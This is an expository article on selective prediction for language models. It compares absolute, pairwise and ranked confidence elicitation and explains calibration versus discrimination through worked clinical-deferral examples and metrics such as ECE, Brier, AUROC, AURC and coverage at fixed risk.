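# Relative and absolute confidence elicitation for AI selective prediction and abstention

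## Selective prediction, deferral and the ways of asking for confidence

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and withholds an answer on the rest, based on a score of its confidence in each answer. The withheld cases usually go to a person. A clinic might let a language model (a program trained to produce text, such as GPT or Claude) reply to routine patient messages, while a clinician takes the messages the model is likely to get wrong. This works only if someone can tell which messages those are. One obvious way is to ask the model, either about each answer separately ("how sure are you, from 0 to 1?") or by comparison ("which of these two are you surer of?"). The practical question is which way of asking helps a system choose what to hand over, and what resources each requires.

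The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than language models. In 1957 C. K. Chow described an optimal system for recognizing characters, with one output channel for each character and one for rejection. In 1970 he gave an optimal rejection rule and related the error rate to the rejection rate. Chow assumed full knowledge of the probabilities behind the data, which nobody has in practice. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked what a system can guarantee when it learns from a finite sample, and adopted the term "selective classification" for the field. They showed that in a noise-free problem with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right, a learner can keep every rule that fits its training data and answer only where all those rules agree. It then never errs on the cases it answers, and the share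 it must refuse shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite list of rules this guarantee can fail, and in the worst case the learner has to refuse everything.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. A message is ambiguous if its symptoms fit two illnesses equally well, and novel if it is about a disease that never appeared in the training data. A single confidence score must be low in both cases for the model to abstain.

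### The parts of a selective predictor

A selective predictor has an answerer, a confidence score and a threshold. In the notation of Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the answerer *h* produces an answer *h(x)* to a case *x*, the function *g* gives that answer a score, and the system releases the answer if *g(x, h)* ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe the result on *N* cases:

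- coverage(τ) = (number of cases with a score of at least τ) / *N*
- selective risk(τ) = (number of wrong answers with a score of at least τ) / (number of cases with a score of at least τ)

Suppose 1,000 patient messages arrive and the model would answer 100 of them wrongly. With some threshold it answers 700 and passes 300 to the clinician, and 21 of the 700 answers are wrong. Coverage is 70% and selective risk is 3%, down from the 10% that patients would face if the model answered everything. The other 79 errors are among the 300 messages that the clinician reads. So are 221 messages that the model would have got right, and the clinician's time on those is the price of the arrangement. (These figures are invented. Real ones come below.)

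Selective risk covers only errors in the answers the system does not withhold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes it as the risk of a "silent" failure. Such failures worry a clinic because a patient receives a wrong answer and nothing flags it.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. A system that refuses every message makes no errors, so a risk figure means little without the coverage. A clinic can set a maximum risk and find the highest coverage that stays within it, a problem that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyzes. Or it can assign a loss to each error and each referral and derive the threshold from those losses.

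Abstention means giving no answer to a case, while deferral means passing the case to a human or to another system, such as a larger and more expensive model. A chatbot that replies "I can't answer that" and does nothing more has abstained without deferring. A system that defers can still keep the model's answer. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, notes that the withheld prediction can remain available to an expert as a lower-confidence candidate. Similarly, a clinician might open a message and find the model's draft below it.

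Either the user or the model can decide when to abstain. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a small decision model trained on the outputs of larger ones, contrasts a threshold that the user applies afterwards with an "I don't know" option that the model can choose. The user can change the threshold at any time but has little control over how readily the model chooses "I don't know", because that tendency comes from training. An application can combine the two.

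Recent medical experiments give reason not to rely on the model's own choice alone. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) took 50 synthetic patient cases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each, giving 200 situations in which a model had to act. When the model Qwen 3.8 27B could only decide or abstain, it decided correctly in 105 situations, decided wrongly in 32 and abstained in 63. Its coverage was 68.5% and its selective risk about 23%, which is far too high for a clinic, and there was no threshold to adjust. Yang and Wu then gave three models a further option, to ask for one more piece of information before deciding or deferring to a clinician. Even with all the evidence revealed, at least two of the three models chose different actions in 37 of the 50 cases. For Qwen, the only model tested both ways, the extra option prevented 14 of the 32 wrong decisions but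 also 43 of the 105 correct ones. The cases are synthetic and few, and nobody has labeled which action was right in each, so the results show how differently the models behave but not which behaves best.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded answers to clinical questions and could use a label to abstain. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the two models whose grades came closest to the physicians' never abstained. A clinic that relied on those models to abstain would have no signal for routing a case to a physician. With a separate confidence score, the clinic could at least choose its own cutoff.

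### Where a confidence score can come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in its answer are one source of confidence. A second source is agreement: sample several answers to the same question and see how many coincide. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Or they can ask the model, which yields what the field calls verbalized confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare what these sources require:

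| Source | Access to the model | Cost relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | 1× |
| Agreement among *k* samples | Text output only | *k*× |
| Trained probe | Internal activations | About 1× |
| The model's own statement | Text output only | 1× |

The requirements in the access column often determine which methods are practical. As *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out, most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. Some providers release a limited number of them, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probability of the token that names the chosen class. This is straightforward when the answer is a single label, but harder for a paragraph of medical advice, because the model can word the same advice in many ways and its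 probability is spread across all of them. Measuring agreement between samples has a similar problem, which methods such as semantic entropy address by grouping the samples by meaning before counting them. A probe takes little compute to run once trained, but it needs access to the model's internals, and its training may not carry over to new tasks. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can judge the actions of a model that works through a long task with tools.

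Some methods draw on more than one source of confidence. P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Self-consistency methods measure agreement among samples, and some also ask the model to state a confidence score with each sample, then combine those scores with the agreement.

No source of confidence performs best in every setting. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods on three sets of medical cases. Some methods that ask the model for its confidence did better on two sets and markedly worse on the third, which came from licensing examinations. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that earlier comparisons between stated confidence and the alternatives disagree. It shows that one reason is the choice of measure, which can change the apparent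 winner even when the answers stay the same.

### Three formats for the question

Absolute and relative elicitation are both ways of getting the model's own statement. Absolute elicitation asks for a confidence score on one answer with no other question in view. Relative elicitation asks how confidence in one answer compares with confidence in others, two at a time (pairwise elicitation) or three or more at once (ranked elicitation). Sample prompts might read:

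- Absolute: "Answer the question and give a score from 0 to 1 for how sure you are."
- Pairwise: "Here are two questions and your answers. Which of these two did you answer more surely?"
- Ranked: "Here are ten questions and your answers. Order these ten answers from most to least sure."

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) used absolute and pairwise prompts close to the ones here and turned the pairwise choices into scores with rating methods from competitive games. It mentions comparing more than two questions at once as future work.

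The formats differ in how much one reply can convey. A pairwise comparison has two possible replies, while a ranking of ten answers has 3,628,800 and settles 45 pairs at once. Pairwise replies can also contradict each other, as when the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single ranked list can't contain such a cycle, but this is because the format rules it out, so it doesn't show that the model's judgment is any steadier.

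Absolute and relative elicitation also differ in how much computation they need. A model can give a score from 0 to 1 in the same reply as its answer, which adds almost no computation. Comparing every pair among 1,000 patient messages would take 499,500 further calls to the model. A sample of pairs can be enough to build an approximate order, but even ten comparisons per message means 10,000 calls. Ranking the messages in lists of ten would take only 100 calls to include every message once. But the safest answer in one list could be worse than the riskiest in another, so some messages would have to appear in several lists to connect the rankings.

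### Order and probability

The formats differ in whether they ask for ordinal or cardinal information. Ordinal information ranks answers from more to less safe. Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences. A probability is the most useful kind of cardinal information here because it measures how safe an answer is on a scale that still has meaning outside the batch.

Suppose a clinic's model is surest of its answer to a message about a tetanus booster, less sure about a drug interaction, and least sure about a child's rash. Its chances of being right could be 99%, 97% and 95%, or they could be 90%, 50% and 10%. A clinician with time for one message should take the rash in either case, because she only needs to know the order. But if the clinic lets the model answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right, the model may answer all three messages in the first case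 and none in the second. Comparing the messages with each other can't show which case the clinic is in.

Sorting probabilities gives a ranking, but turning a ranking into probabilities requires outside evidence, such as a record of how often answers at each position were right. This is easy to miss because scores aggregated from comparisons often look like probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale their final scores to run from 0 to 1, so the lowest-scoring answer in the set gets 0 and the highest gets 1, whether the model was right about nearly all the questions or nearly none.

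Conversely, a number that looks like a probability may be useful only for ranking answers. If the answers to which a model assigns "0.9" are right 70% of the time, correcting the number to 0.7 makes it accurate but does little to improve the choice of which cases to hand over. Rabanser and Papernot show that corrections of this sort, which rescale the scores without reordering them, do little to bring a selective predictor closer to the ideal one. Stating the right probability (calibration) and ranking right answers above wrong ones (discrimination) are separate, and a format may help with one and not the other.

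### Comparing questions, answers and people

The word "relative" covers several comparisons that are easy to confuse. Selective prediction requires comparing confidence across different questions, such as whether the model is more confident in its answer about the booster or its answer about the rash. That comparison determines which message goes to the clinician first.

Comparing candidate answers to one question is different from comparing confidence across questions. A model might consider eczema, ringworm and scabies for the same rash and rank eczema highest. This helps it pick an answer but doesn't settle whether to send it, since eczema may be the best of three poor guesses. Much of the evidence that models are good at comparing comes from this setting. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in which models judged an answer better when they could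 compare several sampled answers. They also point to the common practice of training models on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. Both make it plausible that models can also compare their confidence across questions, but neither shows that they can.

The remaining comparison is between the model and the human on the same question. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about the rash, and a clinician who sees only the message has a 55% chance. On a drug dose, the model has a 90% chance and the pharmacist 99%. A system that defers the cases it is least sure of will hand over the rash first, although the clinician is slightly less accurate, and keep the dose, although the pharmacist would make nine fewer errors in every hundred. Research on "learning to defer" addresses this problem. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this research to Madras and colleagues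 (2018), who treated deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of human and machine, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who worked out how to train the predictor and the deferral rule together. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses the idea of comparative advantage to argue that a system should defer where its uncertainty favors the expert, not merely where it is uncertain. Asking a model how sure it is, in any format, provides information only about the model, so the comparison also requires data on how often the human is right.

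## Discrimination and calibration

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* that occurs, a share *p* of the answers with that score are right, or Pr(right | score = *p*) = *p*. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. It is perfect when every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, and absent when right answers are no more likely than wrong ones to have the higher score. A model that gives .51 to all its right answers and .50 to all its wrong ones therefore discriminates perfectly.

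That model is badly calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and have scores that are useless for deciding which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes such a model, which is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of .6.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

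ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*.

### Ten answers

The following invented example shows the arithmetic. A model gives ten answers, A to J, and states its confidence in each. Seven answers are right (R) and three are wrong (W).

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | A (R), B (R), C (W), D (R) | .75 | .20 |
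| .90 | E (R), F (R), G (W), H (R) | .75 | .15 |
| .80 | I (R) | 1.00 | .20 |
| .60 | J (W) | .00 | .60 |

With one bin for each stated value, ECE = .4 × .20 + .4 × .15 + .1 × .20 + .1 × .60 = .22. This value depends on the choice of bins. If I and J shared a bin, the model's underconfidence about I would cancel part of its overconfidence about J, and ECE would drop to .18 without any change in the scores.

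Now suppose someone also asks the model to compare its answers, and the comparisons add up to the order A B D E C F H I G J, from most to least sure. This order has no ECE because it contains no probabilities. It can still tell a clinic what to defer. If the clinician has time for two answers, the stated scores send her I and J. She catches one error, and two of the eight released answers are wrong. The comparison-based order sends her G and J, and only one of the eight is wrong. (Whether real comparisons do better than real scores is an empirical matter. Here they do because the example is built that way.)

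Finally, replacing all ten stated scores with .70, the model's overall accuracy, reduces ECE to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for reporting a discrimination measure alongside ECE. With a constant score, the clinic would have to pick its two answers at random and would catch 0.6 errors on average.

### The Brier score and its three parts

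The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

Here *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with ECE, which a forecaster can push toward zero by always predicting the overall accuracy.

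In the example, however, the constant wins here too. The stated scores have a Brier score of .215, mostly because of the two confident errors C and G, and the constant .70 has .21. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how this happens. Group the answers by stated confidence, and let *p*ₖ be the confidence in group *k*, *a*ₖ the share of that group that is right, and *a* the share of all answers that is right. Then Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

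- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *a*)²
- uncertainty = *a* × (1 − *a*)

Reliability is a squared version of ECE, so despite its name it is a penalty, and zero is best. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups departs from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence score can change it. The three terms are .065, .060 and .21 for the stated scores, and 0, 0 and .21 for the constant. The stated scores contain information about which answers are right, but the penalty for their miscalibration is slightly larger than the benefit of that information.

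*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) gives the terms another, more concrete interpretation. Replacing each stated score with the accuracy of its group changes .95 and .90 to .75, .80 to 1, and .60 to 0. This lowers the Brier score from .215 to .15, and the drop of .065 is the reliability term. The constant forecast has a Brier score of .21, which is .06 worse than that of the corrected scores, and this difference is the resolution term.

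Resolution is close to discrimination but is not the same thing, because the squares in its formula discard direction. Answer I adds .009 to the resolution, since its group is right more often than average, even though the model placed I below the two errors C and G. A model that was always sure when wrong and unsure when right would have the highest possible resolution and an appalling order. High resolution therefore means that the scores are informative, but someone may have to turn them around before using them. (Psychologists who study people's judgments of their own knowledge often use "resolution" for discrimination itself, as Yona and colleagues note.)

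The decomposition is exact when all the scores in a group are identical, but only approximate with wider bins. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, also state it for isotonic regression, which needs no bins because it fits a never-decreasing curve from scores to accuracy. In both versions, the resolution term measures how much information the forecasts contain. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) warns that methods which check only calibration miss this.

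### Rescaling repairs the numbers and keeps the order

Suppose the clinic learns that its model is overconfident and passes every score through a strictly increasing function *f*. This preserves the order of the scores, so the answers that cleared a threshold τ before the change are exactly those that clear *f*(τ) afterwards. At any given coverage, the system answers the same cases and makes the same errors.

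In the example, let *f* turn .95 into .80, .90 into .75, .80 into .70 and .60 into .10.

| Scores | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | .22 | .065 | .060 | .21 | .215 |
| Constant .70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .21 | .21 |
| Rescaled | .06 | .011 | .060 | .21 | .161 |

ECE falls by almost three quarters. The model's scores now have a clearly better Brier score than the constant, but the constant still has a better ECE. The clinician with time for two answers still receives I and J and misses C and G.

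No strictly increasing function could have calibrated these ten scores perfectly. The answers at .95 and .90 were right equally often, so perfect calibration would give them the same score, and it would raise I above both. One answer is too little evidence to justify raising I. The rescaling above also benefits from hindsight, because its values were chosen to fit the same ten answers used to test it. A clinic has to fit its function on earlier cases and rely on new cases being similar.

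### The gap to a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot (October 2025) compare a selective predictor with an ideal one that has the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy *a*, the ideal accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* ≤ *a* and *a*/*c* when *c* > *a*. The gap Δ(*c*) is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the ten-answer example at 80% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Ranking by stated scores gives 75%, a gap of 12.5 points. The comparison-based ranking has no gap.

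This is a demanding standard because the ideal order depends on how each answer turned out. If every answer in a batch really had a 70% chance of being right, no score computed in advance could do better than chance, and the constant .70 would be all there was to know. Rabanser and Papernot therefore present an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

Δ(*c*) ≤ ε(Bayes) + ε(approximation) + ε(rank) + ε(statistical) + ε(miscellaneous)

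The Bayes term covers cases that are ambiguous for any model, and the approximation term covers the limits of this one. The statistical term comes from testing on a finite sample. The miscellaneous term covers imperfect training and new cases that differ from the old. The ranking term is the one that a better confidence score can reduce directly. Let η(*x*) be the chance that the model's answer to case *x* is right, let *A* be the set of cases the system answers at coverage *c*, and let *A*\* be the equally large set with the highest chances. Then

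ε(rank) = average of η over *A*\* − average of η over *A*

A strictly increasing rescaling leaves *A* as it was, and so leaves this term as it was.

Their main experiments use image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained three networks and compared four sources of confidence. One was the highest class probability. Another was the same probability after temperature scaling, a standard correction with a single adjustable number. The others were self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples as the network learns, and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), reports these results, with the gap averaged over all coverages:

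| Source of confidence | Small network: ECE / gap | ResNet-18: ECE / gap | WideResNet-50: ECE / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | .142 / .086 | .052 / .033 | .066 / .031 |
| After temperature scaling | .008 / .085 | .045 / .033 | .050 / .032 |
| Self-adaptive training | .116 / .081 | .034 / .028 | .046 / .028 |
| Ensemble of five | .019 / .065 | .026 / .026 | .030 / .026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the ECE of the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was about a quarter smaller. That improvement may not all come from better ranking, because an ensemble also gives different answers from a single network. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that methods that change the training affect accuracy and ranking together.

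They found the same pattern in a small test of a language model, Gemma 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE but did not change the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. They measured confidence as the probability of the first answer token, so the results are only indirect evidence about confidence that a model states in words or numbers. The gap also depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it averaged .018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and .316 on the noisiest.

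### Recalibration that does change the order

Temperature scaling can change the order in which cases rank by confidence when there are three or more classes, though not when there are two. It divides the raw score of every class by a number *T* and then converts the results into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At *T* = 1, the top class has a probability of .576 in the first case and .512 in the second. At *T* = 3, the order reverses, with probabilities of .411 and .428. In the first case, the other two classes are both moderately behind the top class, and both gain as the probabilities flatten out. In the second, one class was already almost level with the top class and the other was far behind.

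Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument isn't quite enough, because a swap only requires the two confidences to cross somewhere between the old temperature and the new one. The experiments are better evidence, because temperature scaling changed the gap in the table above by at most .001. Earlier studies, however, found that it slightly improved selective prediction. None of this applies to a single stated number such as ".9", because temperature scaling also needs scores for the other classes.

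Ties are a more serious problem for stated confidence. Histogram binning, another common correction, gives every score in an interval the same new value, and the system must then choose among the tied answers at random. The thesis listed a form of binning as a way to improve the order, along with vector scaling, which can reorder answers because it adjusts each class separately. The October paper advises against both, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which these methods consistently made discrimination worse.

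A model's own scores can also contain ties. In the ten-answer example, the model gives .95 to A, B, C and D, so no function of that score can separate the wrong answer C from the three right ones. The comparison-based order separates them by placing C after E, so it must reflect information missing from the stated scores.

Another way to add information is to recalibrate using features of the case. Suppose that in a clinic's records, answers with a stated confidence of .90 are right 97% of the time on vaccinations and 60% on rashes. Correcting the two topics separately changes .90 to .97 for vaccinations and .60 for rashes, so answers about rashes now go to the clinician first. This recalibration improves the order because it uses the topic as well as the score. Theorists call calibration across many such subgroups multicalibration.

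To test how much information about errors their classifiers' confidence left unused, Rabanser and Papernot trained a second, small network to predict each classifier's errors from its internal features. On the easy CIFAR-10 images, the second network added little to the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100, it added a good deal to the raw and temperature-scaled scores but little to those from self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On StanfordCars, which has 196 classes of car, it added little to the ensemble's scores but more to all the others. A clinic could run the same test on its own records. If a simple classifier predicts the model's mistakes better than the model's confidence does, the ranking of cases by confidence can be improved.

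### Similar calibration, different resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (October 2026) encountered the weakness of ECE in practice in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of questions, three of factual recall and three of mathematics, and compared three confidence signals. The verbal signal used five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to probabilities. The behavioral signal was the agreement among ten sampled answers. The internal signal came from a probe trained to predict, from the model's activations before it answered, whether the samples would disagree.

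They preregistered the prediction that the behavioral signal would have the best calibration and the verbal signal the worst. The prediction failed, with an ECE over all the test questions of .036 for the verbal signal, .043 for the behavioral signal and .037 for the internal signal, and a difference between best and worst that was within the margin of error. But these figures come from different sets of questions, because not every signal was available for every question. In a follow-up run, for instance, the verbal signal covered 1,166 questions and the behavioral signal 2,451.

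For a fair comparison, Ghosh and colleagues took the 842 questions with all three signals, of which the models answered 28% correctly:

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .037 | .002 | .032 | .171 |
| Internal | .050 | .002 | .052 | .152 |
| Behavioral | .070 | .008 | .064 | .147 |

The signals are no longer nearly equal when compared on matched questions. The verbal signal has the best ECE, and the behavioral signal has the worst, almost twice as high. But the behavioral signal also has twice the resolution of the verbal one, which outweighs its poorer calibration and gives it the best Brier score. Choosing by ECE would therefore mean choosing the verbal signal, which is the least informative about which answers are wrong. The behavioral signal also requires the most computation, about ten times as much as a single answer.

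The verbal signal got its low ECE in much the same way as the constant .70. After calibration it stayed near the overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above .50. The form of the question also mattered. When the researchers used a separate prompt to ask for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, and the numbers barely correlated with the labels. Even the verbal signal's modest resolution may be overstated, because the researchers calibrated each combination separately. The corrected scores therefore partly reflect which question set was hard, which a clinic could learn without asking the model anything. The models are small and from one family, and the matched questions cover only ten of the 30 combinations, so the exact ratio may not carry over to stronger models.

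Discrimination can also depend on when the model states its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence on mathematics problems before and after it solved them. It measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. AUROC was .50 before solving, the same as guessing, and .79 afterwards. A clinic that tries to save money by asking for confidence before the model drafts a reply could get scores that rank right replies above wrong ones no better than chance.

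### Whether abstention needs calibration

Results like these can suggest that only discrimination matters for abstention, a view Yona and colleagues come close to. They simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of .71. To cut the error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of .85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it would have to withhold about 28%. They recommend that researchers stop relying on ECE and plot the full trade-off between errors and withheld correct answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* gives more weight to calibration and describes ranking measures as less interpretable and less useful for deployment.

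For a fixed batch and a fixed number of referrals, Yona and colleagues have the better case, since the clinician needs only the order.

The claim fails when the clinic also has to decide how many answers to refer. Suppose it wants to release only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. With the stated scores it releases A to H, and 25% of them are wrong. With the rescaled scores, which put the answers in the same order, it releases nothing. The comparison-based order doesn't show where to stop, because a batch of safe answers and a batch of poor ones can have the same order. The same problem arises if the clinic weighs the harm of wrong answers against that of unnecessary referrals. If a wrong answer does as much harm as ten unnecessary referrals, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below one in ten, and the clinic needs a probability or a record of past outcomes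 to apply that rule.

Always referring the same share doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose 100 messages arrive each day and the clinician reads the 20 the model is least sure about. On Monday the model makes 2 errors, and on Tuesday, during an outbreak of an unfamiliar illness, it makes 40. Even with a perfect ranking, 18 of Monday's referrals are unnecessary, and 20 of the 80 answers released on Tuesday are wrong. With calibrated probabilities, the clinic could see that it should refer more on Tuesday, provided they were still calibrated that day. That is doubtful, because calibration and ranking both tend to get worse when new cases differ from old ones. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on corrupted photographs and on tissue scans from a different hospital system, the gap to a perfect ranking widened.

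## Measures of how well confidence ranks answers

AUROC is the share of right-wrong pairs that a score puts in the correct order. To compute it, pair every right answer with every wrong one, count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, and count each tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of right answers with confidence above each threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. This area equals the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

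The ten answers from the previous section, seven right and three wrong, make 21 such pairs. The stated scores order 10 pairs correctly and 5 incorrectly, and tie the other 6. With each tie counted as half, their AUROC is 13/21, or .62. The comparison-based ranking orders 18 of the 21 correctly, for an AUROC of .86. Its three errors all come from placing the wrong answer C above the right answers F, H and I.

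AUROC is the probability that a model, when comparing one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones, says it is more confident in the right one. Pairwise elicitation asks the model to make this same comparison. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If a clinic's model answers 900 messages correctly and 100 wrongly, 82% of all possible pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. AUROC ignores those pairs, although comparing them can still help to rank all the answers in a single order.

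### Ties and coarse scores

The AUROC of the stated scores depends on how the six ties in the example are broken. It is 16/21, or .76, if every tie-break ranks the correct answer higher, and 10/21, or .48, if every tie-break ranks the incorrect answer higher. Counting each tie as half gives the average over random tie-breaks.

Coarse scores lose information even when the judgment behind them is good. Suppose the model ranked the answers in the comparison-based order but could only report "sure" for the top five and "unsure" for the rest. It would tie C with four right answers, and G and J with three each. AUROC would drop from .86 to .62, no better than for the stated scores. So when comparisons have a higher AUROC than stated scores in an experiment, the reason may be only that they produce fewer ties. To test whether the comparisons also reflect better judgment, a researcher can count the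 pairs that the stated scores tie and check how the comparisons do on the other pairs.

### Error rates across coverages

The risk-coverage curve shows coverage and error rate, which a clinic needs for planning and AUROC does not provide. The curve is built by adding answers one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and recording the share of wrong answers among those included so far. AURC is the average of these shares. Selective accuracy AUC is the same average for right answers, so the two add up to 1.

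Even a perfect order has an AURC above zero if the system makes any errors, because at full coverage it releases all of them. Excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues proposed in 2019, subtracts this unavoidable part. Rabanser and Papernot point out that it equals the gap they define between a system's order and a perfect one, averaged over all coverages.

AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, comes from *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, by Traub and colleagues (2024). It multiplies the selective risk by the coverage before averaging. The product is the share of all cases, including withheld ones, that receive a wrong answer. If a system answers ten of 100 patient messages and gets one wrong, the selective risk is 10%, but 1% of all the messages receive a wrong answer.

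The measures give these values for the ten answers, with random tie-breaks:

| Scores | AUROC | AURC | Selective accuracy AUC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | .62 | .252 | .748 | .140 |
| Comparison-based order | .86 | .116 | .884 | .090 |
| Constant .70 | .50 | .300 | .700 | .165 |
| Perfect order | 1.00 | .065 | .935 | .060 |

Here all four measures agree about which scores are better. They need not.

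### Where AUROC and AURC disagree

Take a model with two right answers and two wrong ones. It could rank them right-wrong-wrong-right or wrong-right-right-wrong. Both orders get two of the four mixed pairs correct, so both have an AUROC of .5, but their error rates differ:

| Coverage | Right-wrong-wrong-right | Wrong-right-right-wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
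| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| AURC | .417 | .583 |

The first order has the better AURC because an error near the top of a ranking counts toward the running error rate at every later step, and raises that rate most when few answers have been included. In a batch of 1,000, an error in first place adds more than three times as much to AURC as an error in 100th place. It adds only 11% more to AUGRC, and the two orders above have the same AUGRC.

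That is no accident. Draw two answers at random from a large batch. AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and still ranks above the second. If the second is right, the pair is in the wrong order, and if the second is also wrong, the first ranks higher half of the time. With an accuracy of *a*, this gives

AUGRC = *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *a*)²

For a fixed set of answers, then, AUGRC and AUROC always prefer the same ranking, and AURC may prefer another.

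An order with a lower AURC can still be worse for a particular application. A clinic that wants its model to answer three quarters of the messages would do better with the second order above, which has a higher AURC but half the error rate at 75% coverage. When the intended coverage is known, the risk at that coverage is the more useful measure, and the averages serve only as a summary.

### Coverage at a fixed risk

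Many users start from an error rate they can accept. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) defines coverage at risk *r*, or C@*r*, as the largest share of answers a system can release by setting a confidence threshold, with an error rate among the released answers of at most *r*. C@5 is the coverage at a risk of 5%.

In the ten-answer example, the comparison-based order has a C@5 of 40% because its first four answers are all right. The stated scores have a C@5 of zero because their highest threshold releases A, B, C and D together, one of which is wrong, and no lower threshold brings the error rate below 22%. Ties lower C@5 more than they lower AUROC, because a threshold must release all of the tied answers in a group or none of them.

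The same thing happens with real models. Rodriguez and Rohrbach compared several ways of training a language model to state its confidence, most of which reward scores near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. The trained models tend to give scores at the extremes or at round values such as .8 and .9. On three sets of mathematics problems, one of these methods had an AURC of .176 and a C@5 of zero. Another had a worse AURC, .193, but a better C@5, 0.8%. Their own method, which rewards scores relative to those of other questions, had an AURC of .125 and a C@5 of 42.4%. A separately trained classifier had almost the same AURC, .128, but at a risk of 1% it covered only 5.9% of the problems, against 18.2% for their method, a difference that a user with a strict limit would notice.

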